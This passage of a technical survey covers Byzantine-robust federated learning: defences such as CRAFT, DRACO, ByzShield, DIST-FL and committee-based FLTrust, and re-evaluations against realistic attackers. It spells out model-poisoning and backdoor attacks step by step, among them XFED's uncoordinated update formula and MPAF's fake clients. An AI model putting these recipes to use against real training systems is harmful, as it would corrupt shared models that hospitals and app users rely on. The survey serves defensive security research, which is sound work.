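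An honest majority limits how far the centre can be from the honest clients. With 25 clients, the ball contains at least 13, so it includes at least four honest clients if nine are malicious and at least one if 12 are. Suppose all honest footprints lie within a distance R of some middle point. Any honest client is then within 2R of every other, so its ball has a radius of at most 2R, and the winning ball cannot be larger. Because the winning ball contains an honest client, its centre is within 2R of that client and therefore within 3R of the middle point. With 13 attackers this argument fails, because the ball may contain no honest clients.

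Confining the centre still does not limit the attackers' share of the weight. A client halfway from the centre of the ball to its edge has a weight of 0.5, and one on the edge has 0.06. If attackers can make the ball small and place their updates at its centre, they can outweigh the honest clients.

As a simplified example, suppose each footprint is a single number. Sixteen honest clients have footprints at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 15, and nine attackers all have a footprint of 1.5. A ball centred on an attacker contains all nine attackers at distance zero and needs only four honest clients to reach a majority of 13, so its radius is 1.5. The smallest such ball centred on an honest client has a radius of 2. An attacker therefore becomes the centre, and all nine attackers get full weight. The honest clients at 1 and 2 get 0.84 each, and the other 14 together get about 0.13. The attackers have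 83% of the total weight although they are 36% of the clients. If they all send the same update, the weighted median returns it unchanged.

This is the same weakness that identical updates exploit in Krum. Exploiting it requires a harmful update with an ordinary footprint. Shome and Eiers argue that such an update is hard to make, because a change large enough to matter usually alters how the update compresses. They prove that the footprints of honest and malicious clients are separable with high probability if the two groups are farther apart than their combined spread. The proof does not cover groups that overlap, and they support the expected link between harm and footprint with experiments.

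CRAFT's results against existing attacks are encouraging. With nine of 25 clients malicious and IID data, it had the highest accuracy in seven of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best rule in the others. Divide-and-conquer was best in eight, but it needs the number of attackers as an input, and CRAFT does not.

Shome and Eiers also varied the number of attackers on CIFAR-10, using a reversed-average attack. With up to 32% of clients malicious, no attacker entered the majority ball, so none became the centre, and the attackers' combined weight stayed at or below 0.03%. At 44%, some attackers entered, and the attackers' combined weight rose to 1.36%.

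Their test of an attacker who knows about CRAFT was limited. The attacker tried different lengths for a reversed average, ran each through the whole defence and sent the most damaging one. On CIFAR-10 this did little more harm than the standard attack. On Fashion-MNIST it lowered accuracy more than the standard attack did and occasionally gained noticeable weight. The attacker did not try to copy an honest footprint, as the example above requires.

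Honest clients must also be a majority in every round, not just in the population. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, at least five of the ten are malicious in about 36% of rounds. CRAFT also needs honest footprints to form one compact group, so Shome and Eiers recommend it for IID or only mildly uneven data. If 13 of 25 honest clients had one kind of footprint and 12 had another, the smallest ball could cover just the first group and leave the second with almost no weight. In Shome and Eiers's tests with uneven data, attackers always received less than 2% of the weight, but this does not show that every honest group kept its influence.

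### When every node uses its own model

Without a server, there need not be a common reference at all. In peer-to-peer training, each client, or node, exchanges models with its neighbours in a network and combines them itself. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) proposed ClippedGossip for this setting. It resembles centred clipping, but each node uses its own model as the centre:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·(xⱼ − xᵢ)·min(1, τᵢ/‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖).

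Here xᵢ is the node's own model, xⱼ is a neighbour's, wᵢⱼ is the weight the node gives that neighbour, and τᵢ is the node's clipping radius. With a radius of 1, a neighbour with a weight of 0.2 can move the node's model by at most 0.2 per round, whatever it sends.

Yue and colleagues tested Balance with a reference from the server's data. In the original peer-to-peer form, the distance limit shrinks in the same way, but each node measures distance from its own model and then averages the models it accepts with its own.

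An attacker cannot replace a node's own model or win a vote to become its reference. But the node sends its model to its neighbours, so a malicious neighbour can gradually distort it, as attackers do with the centre in centred clipping. At first this affects one node, which then passes its altered model to its honest neighbours.

A node's own model may also be the least representative reference. A client with only fours and fives will have a model far from those of clients with other digits, and clipping limits what it can learn from them. Under Balance, it might reject their models and end up training alone. The guarantee for ClippedGossip also weakens as honest nodes' data differ more. He et al. prove that training reaches a region around a solution, and that the region's size is of order δζ²/γ², where δ is the largest malicious share among any node's neighbours, ζ² measures how much honest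 nodes' data differ, and γ measures how well the network is connected.

Nodes can instead use their neighbours as the reference. One filter in *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) takes the coordinate-wise median of the models a node receives and keeps the models closest to it in direction. This helps a node with unusual data, but it again requires an honest majority, now among each node's neighbours. A node with five neighbours loses that protection if three are malicious, even if the rest of the network is honest.

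The network can also create a dependence on one client. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) studies a family of methods that includes ClippedGossip. The paper's guarantees hold only if the malicious nodes' weight is small enough relative to the network's algebraic connectivity, which is low when cutting a few links would split the network. Suppose two groups of honest hospitals can exchange models only through one other hospital. If that hospital is malicious, it can withhold or alter everything one group learns from the other, even though every honest hospital uses its own model as the reference.

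## From copied gradients to committees and several servers, 2018 to 2026

The defences described so far compare updates that clients computed from different data, so even honest updates differ, and the server has to decide how much difference to accept. It can avoid that decision by giving several machines the same data and the same task. Honest machines then return identical results, and the server can take a majority vote. This approach, called redundancy, comes from data centres, where the server holds the training data and hands out pieces of it to machines called workers.

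Suppose three workers do each piece of work, and each worker independently has a 10% chance of being faulty. The vote can go wrong only if at least two of the three are faulty, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Even then, the faulty workers must return the same wrong answer to win, which rarely happens by accident. Attackers, however, can agree on an answer in advance, so two colluders in the same group always win its vote, even if every other worker in the data centre is honest.

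### DRACO: enough copies for an exact result

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tolerates any s malicious workers by dividing the workers into groups of 2s + 1 and giving every member of a group the same training examples. Even if all the attackers are in one group, its s + 1 honest members outvote them. The server adds up the majority gradient from each group, so the total and the trained model are exactly what they would have been without attackers. This holds however noisy the gradients are, so DRACO needs none of the conditions behind Krum's guarantee.

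Chen and colleagues prove that, with s attackers, no scheme can recover the exact total from fewer than 2s + 1 copies of each gradient. With only 2s copies, the attackers could all send the same false gradient, and the server could not tell those s copies from the s honest ones.

The number of copies therefore grows with the number of attackers. To tolerate 10% malicious workers, the workers must compute every gradient 21 times if there are 100 of them and 201 times if there are 1,000. In a test with 45 workers, five of them malicious, a round of training a large image classifier took about 68 seconds with copied gradients, 30 with plain averaging and 254 with the geometric median. Computing the gradients took almost 13 times as long as under plain averaging, but sending data took up most of the round in both cases.

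DRACO no longer depends on any one worker, but it still needs an honest server with clean data.

### DETOX: fewer copies in random groups

*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) gives up exact recovery so that it needs fewer copies of each gradient. The server randomly divides the workers into groups of r, which stay the same throughout training. It takes each group's majority result, or zero if there is no majority. It then averages these results in batches and applies a robust rule, such as the geometric median, to the averages.

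With 60 workers, six of them malicious, and groups of three, the attackers win an average of 0.5 of the 20 votes. About 2.4% of the robust rule's inputs are therefore malicious, instead of 10%. Rajput and colleagues prove that the expected number of votes the attackers win falls exponentially as the group size r grows. If r is at least 3 + 2·log₂(q), where q is the number of attackers, they are likely to win only a handful of votes, provided their share of the workers is small enough. With 20 attackers among 1,000 workers, this means 13 copies of each gradient, compared with 41 for DRACO.

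The guarantee depends on chance, because an attacker who can see the groups before choosing which workers to compromise needs only six workers to win three of the 20 votes. The attacker then controls 15% of the votes with 10% of the workers, so the voting has made the attack stronger. With 20 of the 60 workers, the attacker could win ten votes, and the robust rule would no longer have an honest majority.

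### ByzShield: spreading the copies

*ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) assumes this attacker, who knows every worker's tasks and corrupts the workers that let it do the most damage. The server splits each batch of examples into more pieces, called files, and assigns them so that any two workers share few files.

With 15 workers and 25 files, for example, the server places the files in a five-by-five grid and uses three Latin squares of the same size, in which each of five symbols appears once in every row and column. The server assigns each worker one symbol in one square, and the worker computes the five files at that symbol's positions. Each file therefore goes to three workers, one per square. Workers from the same square share no files, and with suitable squares, workers from different squares share exactly one.

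Two attackers can win a vote only on a file they have in common, so they can corrupt at most one file in 25. With five fixed groups of three, they could corrupt one group in five. The table shows the largest share of results that well-placed attackers can corrupt.

| Attackers among 15 workers | Fixed groups of three | Files spread by Latin squares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% |
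| 6 | 60% | 48% |

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy report that ByzShield reduced the corrupted share by more than 36% on average compared with earlier work. This advantage shrinks as the number of attackers grows, because more pairs of them share a file. The server takes the coordinate-wise median of the winning results, which gave an average accuracy advantage of 20% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks. Workers compute as much as they would in groups of three, but in the example each sends five gradients instead of one. The design also assumes a reliable server.

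DETOX's guarantee assumes that attackers are placed at random. DRACO's experiments also place them at random, but its theorem covers any s workers, however the attacker chooses them. Both have been described as defences against randomly placed attackers, which understates DRACO's guarantee.

*Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022) uses overlaps between workers' files to find attackers. In one of its assignments, there are seven workers and seven files, three workers process each file, and every pair of workers shares exactly one file. A worker who sends false gradients soon disagrees with others. If the server also reshuffles the files between rounds, attackers each disagree with more workers and the server detects them sooner.

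### Why clients cannot copy one another's work

Federated learning exists because clients cannot share their data, so three hospitals cannot all train on the same patient records. Zizzo and colleagues left DRACO out of their tests for this reason. Without shared data, no two honest clients send identical updates, so the server cannot hold this kind of vote.

A hospital could repeat its own training on three machines and send the majority result. This would protect against a broken machine but not against poisoned records, because all three machines would compute the same poisoned update. In a data centre the server can verify the data, but in federated learning nobody outside the hospital can.

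### Voting among models

In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) propose training many models and having them vote on each prediction. The server trains each model with a small, randomly chosen set of clients and uses the label that most models output. A malicious client can influence only the models it helped to train, which limits how many votes an attack can change.

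Let n be the number of clients, m the number of malicious ones and k the number in each set. If the server trains a model for every possible set, the share of models with at least one malicious client is

q = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. In the worst case, the attack moves all these votes from the leading label to the second. It therefore cannot change the prediction if the leading label is ahead by more than 2q.

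With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and sets of ten, q is 18.4%. A lead of more than 37 percentage points therefore certifies a prediction, regardless of what the malicious clients send or which aggregation rule the server uses. On MNIST, with 20 malicious clients among 1,000, Cao and colleagues certified correct predictions for 88% of test images.

There are far too many possible sets to train a model on each, so in practice the server trains a random sample of models and the certificate holds with high probability. Training hundreds of models takes a lot of computation, and the server has to run all of them for every prediction. Small sets also make each model less accurate, especially when clients hold different kinds of data. But the guarantee quickly fails as sets get larger. With sets of 50, about 64% of the models would include an attacker, and no lead could be large enough for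 the guarantee to hold.

No single update or model determines the result, and the method needs no trusted data. It works only if malicious clients are a small share of the total and an honest server chooses the sets and counts the votes.

### Competing pools on a blockchain

A blockchain can take over some of the server's work. It is a record that many computers keep jointly, in which each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) uses a blockchain to choose between models from separate groups of clients, called pools.

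All pools start a round with the same model. In each pool, a coordinator called a miner combines the clients' updates into a candidate model. The participants score the candidates on a public validation dataset, and the best one goes on the blockchain and becomes the starting point for the next round. An earlier design, Proof of Federated Learning, worked the same way but used plain averaging and chose the most accurate candidate. García-Márquez and colleagues allow other scores and add robust rules such as Krum within each pool.

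Tests of the design used 75 clients per round. The table gives the final percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 when malicious clients flipped their labels and the pools chose the candidate with the lowest loss. For a single server, the two attack columns are separate runs of the same test.

| Method | No attack | Attackers in one pool | Attackers in every pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, one server | 97 | 10 | 10 |
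| Plain average in each pool | 96 | 96 | 16 |
| Krum, one server | 84 | 82 | 84 |
| Krum in each pool | 84 | 84 | 84 |

As long as one pool has no attackers, the design keeps almost all the accuracy of averaging, while Krum loses 13 points of accuracy even without an attack. Once every pool contains an attacker, selecting the best candidate hardly helps. Krum in pools then does no better than Krum on one server, so the protection comes from Krum and not from the blockchain. An attacker who can choose its clients' pools needs only one client in each to defeat plain averaging.

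With attackers in one pool, the backdoor's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70% with averaging in pools and 86% with a single server. García-Márquez and colleagues still consider the attack unsuccessful, because the loss on the backdoor task was high, at 5.96. They suggest that the model gave the attacker's answer with low confidence, and that an operator could filter out such answers. But with ten classes, the model's chosen answer has a probability of at least 10%, so the loss is at most 2.3 whenever the model chooses the attacker's answer. The high average must come mostly from images on which the backdoor failed, so filtering by confidence might miss the cases where it succeeded.

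The blockchain removes the single server, but each round still depends on one winning model and one validation dataset. A biased dataset can favour the wrong pool, and clean validation images don't reveal a backdoor. Each round also wastes most of the clients' work, since the model learns from only one pool.

### Several servers

Replicating the server is the more direct way to avoid depending on a single one. The LiuBei system in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* tolerates a minority of malicious workers. It also tolerates f malicious servers if there are at least 3f + 1 servers in total, so four servers can include one that is malicious.

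Each server combines the gradients and updates its own copy of the model. In each round, a worker downloads the model from only one server. The worker checks whether its gradient has changed by a plausible amount for the distance the model has moved, and whether the new model is close enough to its own estimate. If either check fails, the worker tries another server. At regular intervals, the servers exchange their models, and each server averages the values closest to the median for every weight. This keeps the honest servers' copies from drifting apart.

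If workers queried every server in every round and took a median, 2f + 1 servers would be enough, but this would add heavy traffic. An earlier system, GuanYu, has workers consult a majority of the servers and needs three rounds of communication per training step instead of two. LiuBei's throughput was 70% higher than GuanYu's. Compared with ordinary training on one server, LiuBei took about 24% longer to converge and lost about 5% in accuracy.

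GuanYu works with unlimited message delays, whereas LiuBei assumes a known maximum delay. LiuBei also assumes IID data with little noise, so its guarantee doesn't cover most federated learning.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. A server that aggregates updates inside an enclave cannot secretly change the aggregation rule. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, point out that the server's owner can still block messages to the enclave, or restore an earlier saved state to make it repeat a round.

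Together, these let the owner choose which clients take part. In one test on CIFAR-10, the owner kept excluding clients with pictures of trucks. With a single enclave, accuracy on trucks was 12.5%, even though every client was honest and the server followed its aggregation rule.

Repeating a round can also expose private updates. With plain averaging, the owner runs the round once with all k clients and once without one of them. If the results are G₁ and G₂, the missing client's update is k·G₁ − (k − 1)·G₂. With Krum, the output is already one client's complete update, so the owner only has to find out whose. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving out one client at a time until the output changes. The change is not quite conclusive, since removing a close neighbour can also alter Krum's choice, but further runs could identify the client. Their worst-case estimate of the number of runs is a factorial,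 which seems far too high. For 50 clients, their procedure would need at most 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 repetitions.

DIST-FL uses 2f + 1 servers with enclaves, of which f may be malicious:

1. The servers use a shared random number to select the same clients, who train and send in encrypted updates.
2. One server acts as leader and tells the others which updates it has received. They send it any that are missing.
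3. The leader waits for confirmations from f + 1 servers, at least one of which must be honest, and combines the updates inside its enclave.
4. The servers record the result in a ledger that allows only additions, so that no owner can return to an earlier state.

With DIST-FL, accuracy on trucks was 84.0%. Training converged in 2,350 seconds, compared with 1,210 for a single enclave. A version that sent every client's update through the ledger reached only 33% accuracy after 2,480 seconds, because the updates are much larger than the combined result.

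DIST-FL needs fewer servers than LiuBei for the same f because the hardware stops a malicious server from falsifying the calculation. However, all the servers rely on the same kind of hardware. Wu and colleagues do not consider side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing, and they rely on the aggregation rule to handle malicious clients.

### FLTrust without a server

Clients can also do the server's work themselves. In *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023), clients randomly select a committee from among themselves in each round. Each client splits its update into shares, one per committee member, so that no minority of members can learn anything about the update from their shares. In the simplest form of this technique, a client with the value 7 might send 12, −9 and 4 to three members. Each member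 adds up the shares it receives, and the members' totals add up to the sum of all the clients' values.

The method requires an honest majority on the committee. Suppose the clients draw 46 members, the size Franzese and colleagues use for two of their three rules, from a large population. If 10% of the population is malicious, the attackers' chance of getting at least half the seats is about 8 in a trillion. The chance rises to about 5 in a million at 20% and about 0.35% at 30%. At 30%, drawing a new committee in each of 1,000 rounds would very likely produce at least one without an honest majority.

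Calculations on shares are slow, so Franzese and colleagues move as much work as possible to the clients. For FLTrust, each client scales its own update to length 1 and rotates it so that the first coordinate measures its agreement with the reference. The committee checks only that the update has length 1 and points no more than 90° from the reference. It doesn't need to check how the client produced the vector, because any vector that passes could also have come from correct processing of some update, and FLTrust already has to cope with any update a client might choose.

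They also adapt centred clipping, limiting the change in each weight instead of the length of the whole update. The committee's checks then take less work, but the proof for centred clipping no longer applies, so only experiments support the adapted version's robustness. In the third and simplest rule, robust stochastic aggregation, each client sends one bit per weight, which gives the direction of the change but not its size.

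With 1,000 clients and 100,000 weights, the committee needed about 46 seconds per round to run the one-bit rule. Franzese and colleagues found that FLTrust took about six times as long and centred clipping about 30 times as long, which suggests roughly 5 and 23 minutes per round. The time grows in proportion to the number of weights, so FLTrust would take more than an hour per round for the 1,663,370-weight image classifier. FLTrust also needs a larger committee, with 121 members. If 10% of honest members might drop out, a committee of 46 has to grow to 60 members.

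No single participant can now change the calculation or read the updates, but the committee's version of FLTrust still needs a trusted dataset. If that dataset is biased, the result will be biased even if the committee computes it correctly. Earlier designs required more trust in participants. Franzese and colleagues describe Biscotti, in which one committee selects updates with Multi-Krum and another adds them up, but it is secure only if committee members follow the protocol. Another design also uses Multi-Krum and records models on a blockchain, but it has a single leader in each round.

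### Approximate agreement

Without a server or committee, each client can send its gradient to all the others and combine the gradients it receives. A malicious client can send its gradient to some clients and withhold it from others, so that honest clients combine different sets of gradients and end up with different models. Exact agreement takes t + 1 rounds of messages if up to t clients may be malicious. Approximate agreement is quicker and requires only that the honest clients' results lie within a small distance of one another.

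A good aggregation rule does not guarantee agreement between clients. Cambus and colleagues show this for a method in which each client keeps the n − t received vectors that lie closest together and takes their geometric median. Suppose there are two attackers and eight honest clients, four holding vector A and four holding vector B. One attacker sends an extra copy of A only to the clients holding A, and the other sends an extra copy of B only to those holding B. Each honest client receives nine vectors and keeps eight. It may keep five copies of its own vector and three of the other, and the median is then its own vector again. The attackers can repeat this every round and keep the two groups from ever moving closer.

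Cambus and colleagues propose a method that does converge if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. Each client repeats the following steps:

1. For each weight, it drops the t lowest and t highest values if it has heard from everyone, or fewer if messages are missing. The remaining ranges form a box that lies within the honest clients' range on every weight.
2. It computes the geometric median of every possible set of n − t received vectors and finds the smallest box that contains all these medians.
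3. It takes the midpoint of the region where the two boxes overlap and sends this to the others as its new vector.

The honest clients' largest disagreement on any weight at least halves each time, so ten repetitions reduce it to less than a thousandth.

Cambus and colleagues measure accuracy using the same collection of geometric medians. Since nobody knows which n − t clients are honest, any of these medians could be the right one, and the radius of the smallest ball containing them measures the unavoidable uncertainty. Their method's result lies within 2√d times this radius of the honest clients' geometric median, where d is the number of weights. For the 1,663,370-weight classifier, this factor is about 2,580, so the guarantee is very loose.

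For Krum, by contrast, no factor is large enough, even when every vector it receives is honest. Suppose three honest clients send (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a fourth, malicious client sends nothing. There is only one set of three vectors, so the radius is zero. The geometric median of the three vectors is about (0.21, 0.21), but Krum, in the form Cambus and colleagues use, outputs (0, 0). The error is only about 0.30, yet it is larger than any multiple of the zero radius.

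Cambus and colleagues extend the result to Multi-Krum because, they argue, it gives the same output as Krum in this case. This claim is wrong if Multi-Krum averages more than one vector. The conclusion still holds in the example, since averaging all three vectors gives (0.33, 0.33), which also differs from the geometric median.

In tests with ten clients, one of them malicious, the new method reached more than 78% accuracy in every setting. It would be hard to use with many more clients. Each client computes up to 45 geometric medians per repetition when two of ten clients may be malicious, but more than 10 billion when ten of 50 may be.

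## How the defences fare in re-evaluations and in deployed systems, 2022 to 2026

Most of the experiments described so far gave the attacker between 10% and 50% of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), presented at a major security conference in 2022, argued that research on poisoning rested on unrealistic assumptions. It gave the example of Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which gave them inside knowledge of production systems but also an interest in the conclusion.

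### How many clients an attacker can control

Shejwalkar and colleagues listed eight combinations of what an attacker can do, what it knows and how often it acts, and judged only two realistic. In the first, the attacker tampers with the training data on up to 0.1% of clients before training starts and never sees the model. In the second, the attacker fully controls up to 0.01% of clients, reads the shared model whenever the server picks one of them, and writes their updates directly. They set the second limit lower because the attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each or rent a botnet, evade anti-malware software and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone who could corrupt a tenth of an app's users, such as an insider, could probably take over the server too.

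Under plain averaging, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients had tampered data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% of clients sent crafted updates. The researchers attribute these small losses to sampling. If the server draws 50 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients are malicious, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker.

The paper calls averaging "highly robust", which overstates the evidence. On a dataset of purchase records, crafted updates from 0.01% of clients cut accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. For FEMNIST, the paper reports a loss of 10 points in one place and about 2 in another. Its accuracy figures are also the highest reached at any time in training. Because the attacker scales its update enough to ruin the model the first time it is selected, the figure for averaging mostly measures how far training got before then. If 0.01% of clients were compromised,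 a server that drew 5,000 phones per round would include an attacker in about 39% of rounds.

The case for a simple cap on the length of each update is much stronger. With the cap, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious, accuracy fell by up to 5 points with the cap but did not fall with the other two rules. However, the cap takes no more computing time than averaging, while Multi-Krum's time grows with the square of the number of clients.

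Krum seems a poor choice under these assumptions. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on non-IID CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attack, it reached 46.9% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for Multi-Krum and 86.1% for divide-and-conquer. An operator would lose about 40 points of accuracy to prevent an attack that might reduce it by four. Chen and colleagues also found in experiments that rules built to tolerate many attackers can perform worse when there are few or none.

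For banks and hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only tampered data, which did no harm even under averaging. They argue that an attacker is unlikely to break into several professionally run organisations and stay there throughout training, a judgement about security and incentives that their experiments could not test.

### Fake clients

An attacker who cannot take over phones may be able to invent them. Two of FLTrust's designers, Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Zhenqiang Gong, made this reply in *MPAF* (2022). Their fake clients have no data. They share a useless, randomly chosen model θ′, and in each round they send

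λ(θ′ − θ),

where θ is the current shared model and λ is a large number. Every fake client therefore pulls the shared model towards the same useless one, and needs only the broadcast model to do so.

Shejwalkar and colleagues had already answered that an operator with millions of fake accounts should fix its account checks before using federated learning. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) treats the two positions as describing different systems. Gboard and Siri have protections against fake clients, but apps built on third-party software, and networks of traffic cameras or routers, might not.

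The cost comparison assumes that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in 100 of these devices runs the target application. In the following test, the server trained on CIFAR-10 with about 1,000 genuine clients and used the coordinate-wise median. The attacker controlled 20% of all clients in each case.

| Attacker's clients | Cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
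| 1 hijacked, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 200 hijacked | $20,000 | 10.6% |

In the middle row, the attacker trains an image generator on the data of its one real client and uses the synthetic images to craft updates for all the others. This does almost as much damage as hijacking 200 clients, at an eightieth of the price. The prices are assumptions, but the ratio depends mainly on how few devices run the application.

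A cap on length is not enough when 10% of clients are fake. At that level, which cost $112 to reach, accuracy under a tight cap fell to 52.5%. So whether a simple defence is enough depends on how well the operator can verify that its clients are real. Attack research has continued under both assumptions. *BadSampler* (2024) keeps to the ranges Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed, while *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* assumes one fake client for every five genuine ones.

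### Flaws in how researchers test defences

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, examined the tests in 50 papers on defences from leading venues. They identified six choices that can distort the results:

| Choice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Testing only on MNIST | about 30% |
| Using IID data | about 50% |
| Training with one gradient step per round | about 40% |
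| Including a setting with very many clients | 24% |
| Relying on simple attacks, such as flipped labels | about 40% |
| Reporting results for individual clients | 4% |

The first three rows and the fifth are mistakes, while the fourth and sixth show how few papers followed good practice. At least one of the mistakes can make a defence look weaker: training with one gradient step per round is slow, which gives an attacker more time. In one published test on MNIST, an attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. When Khan and colleagues let clients take several steps per round, training needed 50 rounds and the same attack cut accuracy from 98% to 96%.

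They then retested three defences, usually with 20% of clients malicious. The trimmed mean lost less than one point of accuracy on MNIST but up to 50 on CIFAR-10. Results also depended on how the data was divided among clients. Fang and colleagues introduced a split that puts clients in groups and gives everyone in a group the same mix of classes. The Dirichlet split, also common, gives every client its own mix and a different amount of data, which is closer to real datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, with the most uneven version of each split, the same attack left accuracy at 75% with the grouped split and 59% with the Dirichlet split. Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on the grouped kind of split, so their non-IID results may also be somewhat optimistic.

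One of the three retested defences, FLDetector, depends on a reference, though the retests did not include Krum or FLTrust. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from that client's previous update and the change in the shared model, then removes clients whose updates are consistently far from the prediction. An attacker can make the same prediction, so Khan and colleagues' malicious clients sent the predicted update plus a deviation about as large as the usual prediction error. Across 32 combinations of dataset, training method and number of attackers, FLDetector missed at least some attackers in 30 and all of them in 20. On MNIST with 20% malicious clients and one gradient step per round, it missed every attacker and removed 45% of the honest clients.

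Overall accuracy can greatly understate the damage from an attack. Khan and colleagues made one CIFAR-10 class ten times as common as the others and attacked the trimmed mean. Overall accuracy was 48%, but accuracy averaged across classes was 27%, because the model still did fairly well on the common class.

Their large-scale results support the production argument. They trained a language model on posts from about 340,000 Stack Overflow users, with 50 users per round. An attack on plain averaging had no effect when fewer than 2% of users were malicious.

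Weak comparisons also affect claims about attacks. In a distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, and many papers report that this works better than one client using the whole trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, found that none of 19 studies had compared the split trigger with the same number of attackers using the complete one. In their 875 runs, adding attackers raised the backdoor's success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. With equal tuning, splitting the trigger changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points. Most of the reported advantage came from having more malicious clients, so the number an attacker can control matters for backdoors as well.

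### Attackers who do not communicate

Several attacks on Krum rely on colluders who send identical updates and so lower one another's scores. Keeping thousands of hijacked phones in contact is difficult and may expose them. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, therefore designed an attack in which malicious clients never communicate and do not know the server's aggregation rule. Each one does the following:

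1. It trains honestly on its own data, which gives a model with weights φ.
2. It looks at how the shared model has changed in each round so far. For each weight, it takes the median change plus four times the typical deviation from that median. The length of the resulting vector is μ.
3. It sends φ − μ·φ/‖φ‖, which moves the model a distance μ towards zero.

Even without communicating, the attackers shift their models in similar directions because they all start from the same broadcast model. Suppose a model has two weights, currently (3, 4), and honest training takes one attacker to (3.1, 4.0) and another to (3.0, 4.1). If μ is 1, the first shifts its model by (−0.61, −0.79) and the second by (−0.59, −0.81). If both have taken part from the start, they have also seen the same history, so they choose the same μ. A rule that is vulnerable to clusters of similar malicious updates is therefore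 little safer when the attackers don't communicate.

The table shows by how many percentage points the attack lowered accuracy when 20% of clients were malicious. EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, was divided among 50,000 clients, 500 of whom took part in each round.

| Aggregation rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 76.5 | 60.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 51.2 | 21.1 |
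| Coordinate-wise median | 12.2 | 26.1 | 14.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 21.9 | 15.6 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 | 1.8 |

Collusion can still help attackers against a rule that selects updates. On EMNIST, Fang and colleagues' coordinated attack reduced Multi-Krum's performance by 22.6 points. Mouri and colleagues did not test Krum itself, where attackers have less need to coordinate because they only need one of their updates to be selected.

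They recommend FLTrust when the server can collect suitable data, although its accuracy on purchase records fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as they made the root dataset more biased. They also reject the view that averaging is safe in practice, and argue that malware could infect many phones without central control. Such malware would remove the need for coordination, but infecting a fifth of an app's users would still be difficult. The smallest share of malicious clients they tested was 1%, a hundred times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for attackers who write their own updates. Most of the tests also used IID data, a choice that Khan and colleagues criticise.

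### Too few hospitals

A group of hospitals, unlike a phone network, may have too few clients for a defence to work. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets, each divided as in reality between four or six hospitals or regions. Krum needs five clients to tolerate one attacker and Bulyan needs seven, so Krum's guarantee does not cover the four-hospital group and Bulyan's covers none of the three groups.

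In tests with six clients, Krum did badly even without an attack. One task was to predict which of two breast-cancer patients would survive longer. Krum scored 69.0 and averaging scored 82.0, on a scale where 100 means every pair is in the right order. In roughly 73% of rounds, Krum selected the update from Canada, the smallest region, which had 40 training patients. On images of skin lesions, Krum's accuracy averaged over classes was 23.2%, compared with 49.6% for averaging.

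On the skin-lesion data, the coordinate-wise median also depended on one client. One centre holds 53.4% of the training images. If the server weights centres by their number of images, that centre has more than half the total weight, so the weighted median returns its value for every model parameter. Even when every centre was honest, another centre's accuracy fell to 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under weighted averaging. The five smaller centres gained almost nothing by taking part.

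When the largest centre attacked, accuracy under the weighted median fell by 36.5 points. Malkani separated two causes by repeating the training without that centre. Losing its honest data accounted for 11.4 points and the attack for the other 25.1. Under the unweighted median, the missing data accounted for 7.5 points and the attack for 3.8. Without this comparison, an evaluator could conclude that a defence had failed when it had worked reasonably well.

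Malkani recommends applying weights only after filtering, or using centred clipping without weights, which, when nobody attacked, lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points on two datasets and raised it on the third. But the tests did not include an attack designed for centred clipping, such as Özfatura and colleagues' relocated attack.

### When the server cannot see individual updates

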